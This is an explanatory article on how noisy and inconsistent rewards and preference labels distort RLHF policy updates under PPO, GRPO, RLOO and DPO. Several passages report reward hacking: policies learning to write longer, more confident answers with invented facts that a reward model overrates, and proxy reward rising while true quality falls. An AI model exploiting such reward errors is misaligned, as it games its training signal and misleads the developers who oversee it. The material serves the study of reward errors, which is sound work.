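# How noisy and inconsistent rewards make RLHF policy updates unreliable

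## How RLHF turns preferences into a policy update

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tact in a reply or usefulness in a summary, because most people can still read two answers and pick the better one. Developers collect many such choices, train a second network to predict them, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. OpenAI used this method to build InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model.

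Researchers call the score used in training the proxy reward. The true reward is the score a response would get if someone could measure the intended goal without error. The training algorithm receives only the proxy, which is sometimes wrong. How much damage a wrong score does depends on how the algorithm uses it.

### From comparisons to a score

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy, and training changes it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied reinforcement learning to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on tasks such as summarizing news articles. Later work copied the method in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

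RLHF has three stages. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and made a supervised starting model by training GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI fitted a network to the pairs of better and worse responses in each ranking. Finally, OpenAI trained the supervised model by reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, with every reward coming from that network. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

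The fitted network is the reward model. It reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r. The link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. If A scores 1 point higher than B, it predicts that A wins about 73% of the time, and if A scores 3 points higher, about 95%. Training lowers the average of −log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser) over the pairs. This raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, mainly in pairs where the model did not already give the winner a high probability of winning.

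The design therefore allows for some noise. If three in four labelers choose A over B, the best-fitting reward gap is log 3, about 1.1, and if they split evenly, it is zero. Disagreement shrinks the gap, but the gap doesn't indicate whether the cause was taste, carelessness or a hard question. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of held-out labelers 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which left little room for better predictions.

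Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that only differences in score matter. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this also holds for the later stage, policy optimization. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. A reward error of this kind is therefore harmless. For example, if a reward model scores every answer about cooking too high by the same amount, the best policy stays the same.

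### The objective, and what an error does to it

Reinforcement learning now looks for the policy π that maximizes

E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π produces, and E is an average over both. π_ref is the frozen supervised model from which training starts. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy shifts probability onto responses that the starting model rarely gives. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

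Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the outputs varied and coherent, and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. When they trained for positive sentiment without it, the model produced strings of disconnected words.

The objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, the best policy takes the starting model and multiplies the probability of each response by the exponential of its reward over β. (Rafailov and colleagues turned this equation around to get direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.)

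The exponential magnifies reward errors. If the proxy overrates one response by δ relative to another, the optimum multiplies the odds of the overrated response against the other by exp(δ/β). Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to a variance of 1 on the starting model's outputs and used a β of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. With those settings, an error of a tenth of a standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 2.7 for news articles and about 28 for Reddit posts.

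Real runs stop short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a sentiment task and found that the policy was still significantly short of it after two million sampled continuations, though longer training mostly closed the gap. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction in which training pushes the policy than to where a run ends up.

### One step of PPO

Classic RLHF updates the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the algorithm in work on simulated robots and Atari games. One PPO step on a language model goes as follows.

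The current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each complete response, and the algorithm assigns that score to the final token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each token also has its own KL penalty, so a word that the starting model would rarely have used lowers the reward at the point where it appears.

The critic is a network that predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. Ouyang and colleagues started theirs as a copy of the reward model. Training reduces the squared difference between the critic's prediction and the reward that follows. The prediction serves as a baseline, because a raw score means little by itself. A score of 0.9 is good on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0.6, but poor on one where it usually gets 1.5.

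The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, here the reward predicted by the critic. If the critic predicted 0.6 and the response receives 0.9, the advantage is +0.3 and the update makes the response's tokens more likely. If the response receives 0.4, the advantage is −0.2 and the update makes them less likely. A scoring error that lowered the reward by 0.5 would turn the first case into the second.

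PPO usually computes the advantage with generalized advantage estimation, a formula that blends observed rewards with the critic's predictions. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) explains it step by step. A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls the blend. At λ = 1, the estimate is the total reward the response received from that point on, minus the critic's prediction. At λ = 0, the estimate uses the observed reward for only one token and replaces later rewards with the critic's prediction. Low values of λ give steadier estimates but make the update more vulnerable to the critic's errors.

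The advantages enter the clipped loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

L(θ) = − average over t of min( ρ_t · A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t )

ρ_t = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

- θ stands for the policy's adjustable weights, and π_θ is the policy that those weights define.
- t counts the tokens in the sampled responses. a_t is the token at position t, and s_t is everything before it, meaning the prompt and the response so far.
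- π_old is the copy of the policy that wrote this batch. The algorithm replaces it with every new batch, whereas π_ref normally stays put for the whole run.
- ρ_t is the probability ratio. It starts at 1, and a value of 1.1 means that the token has become 10% more likely since the batch began.
- A_t is the advantage of that token.
- ε is the width of the clip. Schulman and colleagues suggested 0.2.
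- clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2, if ε is 0.2.
- min takes the smaller of the two products, and the minus sign turns a quantity to maximize into a loss.

If a token had a probability of 0.10 and got a positive advantage, raising its probability improves the objective only up to 0.12. Above that, the min selects the clipped term, which has zero gradient, so the token stops contributing to the update. With a negative advantage, the same thing happens once the probability falls below 0.08. If other tokens' updates have moved the probability in the wrong direction, the min selects the unclipped term, so the gradient can still move it back.

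Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy, but it doesn't correct the direction, so an advantage with the wrong sign can move the policy as far as one with the right sign. Clipping also matters less for language models than for simulated robots. On seven simulated robotics tasks, where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, Schulman and colleagues got an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. In RLHF, *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) found that clipping was active less than 5% of the time and that removing it made no meaningful difference to learning.

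### Doing without the critic

Ahmadian and colleagues also questioned whether PPO needs its critic. The critic is one of four large models that PPO keeps in memory, and it is meant to lower variance. They argued that a pretrained model needs little help with this because it puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step. When they trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 towards 0, which increased reliance on the critic. That comparison used the reward model's own scores, so it is evidence about how well the algorithm optimizes a proxy. Simpler methods also beat PPO on win rate, by 3.2% to 20.3%.

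One such method is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses the average score of the others as the baseline for each one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the mean score of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1 … r_G) ) / std(r_1 … r_G)

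G is the number of responses in the group, and every token in response i gets the same advantage A_i. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio and, in its standard form, adds the KL penalty directly to the loss.

The scores in a group set the baseline for one another, so an error in one score also changes the advantages of the other answers. Suppose two of four answers to a math problem are right. Correct scoring (1, 1, 0, 0) gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the checker wrongly rejects the second answer, its advantage drops from +1 to about −0.58, the other right answer's rises to about +1.73, and the two wrong answers are penalized less, at about −0.58 each.

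Dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages on prompts where nearly every answer is right or nearly every answer is wrong, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 responses per question. In a group of that size with pass/fail scoring, one pass among 63 failures gets an advantage of about 7.9. On a hard problem, that pass may be a rare success worth learning from or a mistake by the checker, and the formula gives it the same advantage either way.

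RLOO skips the division and leaves each response's own score out of its baseline. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the mathematics, notes that this makes RLOO an unbiased estimator of the advantage. The estimate is unbiased only with respect to the proxy reward, so any errors in the proxy remain.

Public information about which algorithms laboratories use is incomplete. DeepSeek's methods are the most clearly documented. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training with GRPO, and Lambert lists the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as another user. Lambert says only that ChatGPT was "largely known" to have used a variant of PPO. Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey still ranks PPO among the most widely adopted methods for RLHF proper. GRPO is most popular for reasoning tasks, where a program can check the answer. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*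 (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning with software tools, is typical of current work in using a rule-based checker to supply the reward and omitting the KL penalty. Lambert reports that many reasoning projects now omit the penalty.

Much of the recent evidence on reward errors comes from setups like these, since an answer key lets researchers see the true reward and corrupt it by a known amount. The arithmetic from score to advantage is the same whatever produced the score, so findings about that step should carry over to RLHF fairly well. Findings about which errors occur carry over less well, because a learned reward model may have a bias toward long replies that an answer key lacks. Removing the KL penalty also removes a restraint that classic RLHF relies on.

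### What kinds of error, and where they come in

A random error does not depend on the response's content, given the true reward, such as when a labeler means to click on the left answer but clicks on the right one. The policy cannot learn to cause this kind of error. A systematic error depends on a property of the prompt or the response. For example, Zheng and colleagues found that their English reward model gave low scores to replies that honestly admitted a lack of information.

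An exploitable error is a systematic error that gives a bad response a high reward and that the policy can learn to trigger. Zheng and colleagues give an example with two answers to a question about who the gymnast Zou Kai is. One answer gave the correct facts, and a longer one invented a birth date, a birthplace and an Olympic appearance. Their Chinese reward model scored the longer answer significantly higher. A policy can easily learn to write longer, more confident answers.

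Errors enter at four points, starting with the labels. Labelers disagree, make mistakes and take shortcuts. The summarizer that Ziegler and colleagues trained copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Their labels consistently rewarded something other than a good summary, probably because checking for copied text is a quick way to check accuracy.

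The reward model has to generalize from the labels. Most of the comparisons collected for InstructGPT involved responses from the supervised models, but the reward model had to score a policy that increasingly differed from them. Training a policy long enough against such a reward model can lead to overoptimization, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Some developers replace the human labelers with a language model (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF), but its labels have their own inconsistencies and biases.

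The last place error can enter is the advantage estimate, which can be wrong even if every score is perfect. A critic can predict too high or too low a reward, and a group of four responses may happen to contain three unusually poor ones, which gives a mediocre fourth a positive advantage.

The standard algorithms have no way to tell an accurate score from an inaccurate one. DeepSeekMath says current methods fully "TRUST" the reward signal, and gives the example of PRM800K, a set of step-by-step correctness labels for math solutions. Trained annotators labeled it carefully, but about 20% of the labels were still wrong.

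### Two ways for an update to be unreliable

A policy update can be unreliable in two ways. It can have high variance, meaning that different batches of responses push the policy in different directions. It can also be biased, meaning that it is wrong on average, with every batch pushing the policy in roughly the same wrong direction.

A short piece of algebra shows which errors cause which fault. Write ∇log π for the change in the weights that would make a given response more likely. A policy-gradient method such as RLOO or PPO moves the weights, on average, by reward times ∇log π. Now split the proxy reward into the true reward and an error e:

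average update = E( r_true · ∇log π ) + E( e · ∇log π )

The first term is what everyone wants. The second is the contribution of the error, and it vanishes if e has the same average for every response to a prompt. The reason is that probabilities sum to one, so an equal push on all responses cancels out. This is also why subtracting a baseline is safe. An error of this sort adds scatter to individual batches and leaves the average direction alone, and more data is a cure: four times as many independent samples halve the scatter. (Random flips of a pass/fail verdict are a slightly different case. They also narrow the average gap between right and wrong answers, which weakens the useful term.)

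If the error e increases with length, flattery, or confident tone, the second term does not vanish, and a larger batch only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. Exploitable errors are the worst of these because training amplifies them. Once the policy has learned to write overrated responses slightly more often, the next batch contains more of them, and each one again receives a higher advantage than it deserves.

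Ziegler and colleagues ran into the extreme case by accident when a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Because labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished.

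Ordinary bias is harder to catch, partly because the usual training metrics don't reveal it. When Zheng and colleagues ran a plain version of PPO, the training loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but neither human evaluators nor GPT-4 found a corresponding improvement in behavior. Longer responses and the policy's drift from its starting model were clearer warnings.

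## Disagreement and mistakes in human preference labels

When two people compare the same pair of answers and choose differently, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. A preference dataset records a split vote in both cases. The policy should ignore minority votes that are mistakes, but if it ignores votes from people with different needs, it will keep giving those people answers that don't suit them.

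### How often people disagree, and over what

Most public preference datasets can't show which case is more common, because their makers collected one label per pair or merged several labels before release. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets. For MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs. For HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers took the difference between an annotator's two scores as that annotator's preference.

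Under one definition, annotators' preferences diverge when they disagree about which response is better and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. This happened in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, so the data developers trained on showed more agreement than there actually was among annotators.

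The researchers then read diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, six of which are shown below. The columns add up to more than 100% because one pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
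| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53, and people disagreed about which was more useful. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program), a request that can fairly be read in two ways. One response described the server's virtues, and the other acted as the server by printing a command prompt.

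Factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Errors in the responses played a part in at most a quarter, and some annotators missed those errors or minded them less than others did. These percentages are rough, because three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same 100 new pairs (kappa just under 0.6).

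Forcing people to choose one response also makes them appear to disagree when they would accept the same answers. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants accepted or rejected each response separately. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts, and on 79% of the prompts a majority accepted at least two responses. For example, a person asked when Malaysia became independent might reasonably accept 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. However, participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, a majority would have accepted two or more responses on about 80% of prompts. The 79% figure is therefore good evidence that people often accept several answers, but weak evidence that the answers reflect distinct cultural viewpoints.

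### How reward models score divisive pairs

In theory, the Bradley-Terry formula accounts for disagreement, because a split vote produces a small reward gap. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct on either the majority label for each pair or every individual label. On 500 held-out pairs, they measured the probability that the reward model assigned to the response it scored higher, where 0.5 would mean a tie. The results for MultiPref were as follows.

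| Type of held-out pair | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|
| No annotator opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| Annotators diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Each response had annotators who strongly preferred it | 0.820 | 0.690 |

When trained on majority labels, the reward model was slightly more confident on pairs that annotators disagreed on than on pairs they agreed on. Training on every label lowered its confidence on both groups to the same level. On HelpSteer2, however, the model was slightly less confident on the pairs with disagreement (0.722 against 0.751 with majority labels, and 0.678 against 0.718 with all labels).

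A likely reason is that the formula's guarantee applies to pairs with many votes, whereas a reward model has to predict preferences for new pairs from their text. It can learn that people usually like detailed, well-organized answers. It is harder to predict whether a particular answer will annoy a third of its readers, and a single score per response cannot record that prediction.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict a spread of scores. Their mean-variance model gives each response an average reward and a variance, so the difference between two responses' rewards has a bell-shaped distribution. The researchers divided this distribution into regions. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training matches the area under the curve in each region to the share of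 annotators who gave that label.

They tested whether this helped using AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector ranks a random divisive pair above a random agreed one (0.5 for guessing). On MultiPref, an ordinary reward model scored 0.458 when small reward gaps were taken as a sign of disagreement. The mean-variance model scored 0.615 and predicted preferences just as accurately. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts the whole distribution of 1-to-5 scores reached 0.648, about 0.16 better than the ordinary models, but was about two points less accurate at picking the preferred answer. A detector at this level still ranks more than a third of such comparisons wrongly. A developer could use it to choose pairs to review, but it is too weak to be the only basis for deciding which labels to trust.

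### From a 60/40 split to near-certainty

Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, nobody has made a mistake, and the reward model has learned the split perfectly. The reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or 0.405. Putting this gap into the formula for the best policy gives

odds of A at the optimum = starting odds of A × 1.5^(1/β)

If the starting model gives both answers equal probability and β is 1, the odds are 1.5 and the policy picks A 60% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer A. With β at 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the policy picks A about 98% of the time. The 40% of people who prefer B then almost never get it, even though no label was wrong and the reward model was perfect. At the same β, a 51/49 split in preferences becomes a 60/40 split in the policy's answers.

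Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse". They point out that the policy reproduces the reward model's preferences only if β is 1 and the starting model gives every response the same probability, which no language model does. If β is 1 but the starting model favors B by nine to one, the policy picks A only 14% of the time, even though most people prefer A. In their experiments with OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, the starting model usually put nearly all the probability on one response of a pair. They suspect that response length is the cause, because the probability of a whole response falls with every added token.

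Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, −log π(y | x). With this term, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), regardless of how likely the response was under the starting model. In practice, the plain version rewarded nonsense, and perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is, rose to 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. The researchers then limited the change to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model. This version brought the policy 29% (Llama) to 41% (OPT) closer to the reward model's preferences than standard RLHF did. They designed the method to improve this match, so the result doesn't show that users were better off.

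Whether users would be better off depends on what they want from the model. A policy that always answers A gives 60% of users the answer they prefer. A policy that matches the population answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so on average it gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of users the answer they prefer. The "collapsed" policy is therefore better for a user who wants one good answer. Matching makes more sense when the user wants to know the proportions. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain asking a model whether its customers would prefer a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish.

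A policy that matches the distribution of labels also reproduces the labelers' mistakes. If 26% of labels favor a wrong answer by mistake, the policy will give that answer 26% of the time. A low β would suppress these mistakes, but it would also suppress any minority preference with the same share of labels.

### Pooled labels as an election

The pooled scores can also put the wrong answer first when there are more than two answers, or when people care about an answer to different degrees. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trace this to hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the labeler's identity or mood and the instructions in force that day.

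Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose company asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Suppose, using point values made up for illustration, that 80% of users come from high-income families and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant is then worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points on average. But four in five comparisons favor the answer that leaves it out, so Bradley-Terry scores that answer higher by ln 4, or about 1.4. The labels record which answer people preferred, not how much it mattered to them. The researchers prove that, for this reason, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit, however many labels it has.

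They also prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to the value of every response, the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average benefit. Moods and lapses of attention may come close to meeting this condition, but income doesn't, because it affects the value of some answers far more than others.

In general, Bradley-Terry ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to a response's average probability of beating each of the others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 of the 15 pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so Bradley-Terry ranks red first, although three of the five people like blue best.

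If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted Bradley-Terry model gives red a score about 0.3 higher than blue and predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, when the real figure is 40%. With equal starting probabilities and a β of 0.1, the optimal policy then answers red about 95% of the time.

Although green is nobody's favorite, its presence changes the winner. Without it, blue beats red by three votes to two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists a related weakness, that adding near-copies of an option can change the winner. In RLHF, the candidates are the responses the developers sampled for comparison, so the ranking of two good answers can depend on which bad ones were included.

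Labelers who understand the rule can exploit it. If the three blue supporters falsely rank red last, blue wins with 6 points to green's 5 and red's 4. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes the Median-of-MLEs, a learner by Kleine Buening and colleagues that is approximately proof against such tactics.

Several points limit what follows from the voting analysis. Red is a defensible winner because it is everyone's first or second choice, while two of the five people like blue least. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) says the Borda count has strong guarantees, including Pareto optimality, which means that if everyone prefers one response to another, the rule ranks the preferred response higher. The paper also notes that the Borda theorem allows the reward function to take any shape. A reward that is a weighted sum of fixed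 features can't reproduce the Borda count in general, so a real reward model may follow some other rule. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) warns that differences between elections and RLHF affect how the classic theorems apply. For example, a reward model has to rate responses that nobody voted on.

Another reply is that RLHF does respect majorities if a single person labels each comparison. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof of this by Xiao and colleagues. In the color example, one vote per pair makes each result all or nothing, so a color that wins all its comparisons has the most wins. But each majority is then just one person's vote, and a randomly chosen person would still prefer red to blue 40% of the time.

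A majority may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and no set of scores for the three responses can match all of these preferences. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that without a cycle, one response always beats every other head to head, though with a cycle there may be no such response. Researchers have proposed training methods that don't need a single score, such as Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that such proposals make the voting rule explicit but that some of the connections are not yet settled practice. The proposals also involve trade-offs. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes giving groups influence in proportion to their size, and finds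 that its method follows pairwise majorities only as its main parameter approaches infinity.

### Evidence from real reward models

The voting theorems describe an ideal learner with unlimited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a real dataset, Anthropic's collection of comparisons, in which they knew the hidden context. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in one half of the data and the more harmless answer in the other. A reward model trained on both halves is not given the instruction that applied to each comparison.

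The researchers tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The rate was 52.4% after training on the helpfulness labels, 3.7% after training on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% after training on both. On ordinary answers, the harmlessness model agreed with annotators only half of the time, which is no better than guessing. The combined model agreed 68.2% of the time, but in a quarter of the jailbreaks the harmful answer's helpfulness outweighed its harm in the score.

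They then used a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer. They scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, so an answer that pleased one set of annotators and appalled the other got a low score. The jailbreak rate fell to 13.4% for the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness dropped by 2 points. When they used the average of the range instead, both versions did worse than the ordinary reward model, with jailbreak rates above 30%. The benefit therefore came from scoring cautiously, not from predicting a range alone. The method also did poorly when Zhang and colleagues tried the mean-variance version on their two datasets. It picked the preferred answer only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 65% to 68% for standard Bradley-Terry models.

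In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested how disagreement between groups affects the trained policy. Using movie reviews, they set up a majority that wanted positive text and hardly cared about length, and a minority that wanted short text and didn't care about tone. After training with a single reward model, the policy wrote very positive text and ignored length. Short positive text would have satisfied both groups, but the minority's preference had too little weight in the average.

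They also prove a lower bound on how far such a policy falls short of the best one for a given group. The bound grows as the group's tastes become more distinctive, as its share of the labels shrinks, and as β falls. They present this as an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward, but part of it would apply to any method, because no single policy can be ideal for two groups that want opposite things.

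Their alternative sorts the labels into groups, fits a reward model to each, and trains the policy to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. This is clearly an improvement in the movie example, but it gives a small group as much say as a large one. If the sorting step put careless or malicious labelers in their own group, training would focus on satisfying them. Siththaranjan and colleagues make a similar point about intensity, warning that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

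### Labels that are simply wrong

Now suppose that labelers broadly want the same thing and sometimes press the wrong button. Let P be the share who really prefer answer A, and let e be the chance that any label gets flipped. The share of labels that favor A is then

P_observed = (1 − e) · P + e · (1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e) · P

With P = 0.9 and e = 0.2, that is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. The reward gap shrinks from ln 9, about 2.2, to about 1.05, but A still has the higher score, as it does for any e below 0.5. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 they reverse the order.

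The shrinkage is greatest for the clearest preferences. With a flip rate of 0.2, even an answer that everyone rejects would seem to get 20% of the votes, so no gap can exceed ln 4, about 1.4. Clean labels would put an answer that loses 99% of the time about 2.4 points below one that loses 90% of the time, but with flipped labels the difference is only about 0.3. Random flips therefore preserve the ranking but make a terrible answer look much like a poor one.

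More labels can make up for random flips. If the flip rate is e, the useful signal is proportional to 1 − 2e, so the number of labels needed for the same precision on comparisons between nearly equal responses grows as 1/(1 − 2e)². At a flip rate of 20%, this means about 3 times as many labels as with no flips; at 40% it means 25 times as many, and at 45%, 100 times.

Collecting more labels does not help if the mistakes cluster. Suppose labelers get 70% of comparisons wrong in one difficult tenth of the data, such as technical questions where the more confident answer tends to be false, and 14% wrong elsewhere. The overall error rate is still about 20%, but in the difficult tenth most labels favor the worse answer, and a policy can exploit this by learning to sound confident.

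Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of scattered mistakes in preference labels. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model and treated its labels as correct. A 770-million-parameter model then generated pairs of summaries and chat replies for the reward model to label, and the researchers corrupted a known share of those labels. They trained the smaller model on the result with direct preference optimization (DPO) rather than PPO. They scored it by the share of test prompts on which the reward model rated its output above that of its starting version.

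While fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. A steeper drop would be expected there, since the last few points before 50% remove nearly all the signal left in the labels. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons when 45% of the labels were wrong, but lost more than half when the labels were purely random.

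Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise: labels flipped at a fixed rate, flips concentrated on close comparisons, and random errors in the underlying scores. All three did about the same damage at equal noise rates. None was tied to a feature such as length or confidence, so the experiment didn't test mistakes that cluster around such features. A stronger KL penalty didn't help, and sometimes hurt. Discarding low-confidence labels helped with some kinds of noise.

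Both models belong to the T5 family, which was already several years old in 2024. Unlike PPO, DPO also doesn't use a reward model to score new responses from a changing policy. The arithmetic of flipped labels still applies to a reward model, but the exact win rates may differ. Gao and colleagues also cite estimates that 20% to 40% of real preference labels are noisy. One of these estimates counts any disagreement between crowd workers and experts as noise, so it includes differences in taste as well as errors.

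### Correcting for flips in the loss

If developers knew the flip rate, they could work backward from the noisy preferences to the clean ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, build this step into the training loss:

L = −log( (e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1) ), where a = e_flip / (1 − e_flip)

Here Δ is the reward of the labeled winner minus that of the labeled loser, and e_flip is the assumed flip rate. With a = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The constant a matters most when the reward model scores the labeled loser much higher than the labeled winner. The ordinary loss has its largest gradients on those pairs, many of which are mislabeled. Under the corrected loss, their gradients shrink toward zero, and training concentrates on pairs that are hard to tell apart.

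Wang and colleagues tested the loss on a dialogue dataset and a summary dataset, flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels on top of any existing noise. They also applied the same correction to DPO. GPT-5 judged the outputs against those of the starting model. Each cell below gives the win rates in percent at 0%, 20% and 40% added flips.

| Model and task | Ordinary reward model | Corrected reward model | Ordinary DPO | Corrected DPO |
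|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 80.0 / 78.3 / 69.7 | 81.4 / 78.9 / 72.6 | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 | 90.8 / 90.4 / 85.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4 / 76.4 / 69.1 | 82.8 / 83.2 / 77.5 | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 | 86.3 / 85.3 / 77.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 63.4 / 55.5 / 43.9 | 67.6 / 61.8 / 58.2 | 75.4 / 68.2 / 58.2 | 83.4 / 81.2 / 73.0 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3 / 76.2 / 63.3 | 81.5 / 80.0 / 71.6 | 73.9 / 65.4 / 54.5 | 84.6 / 83.0 / 71.3 |

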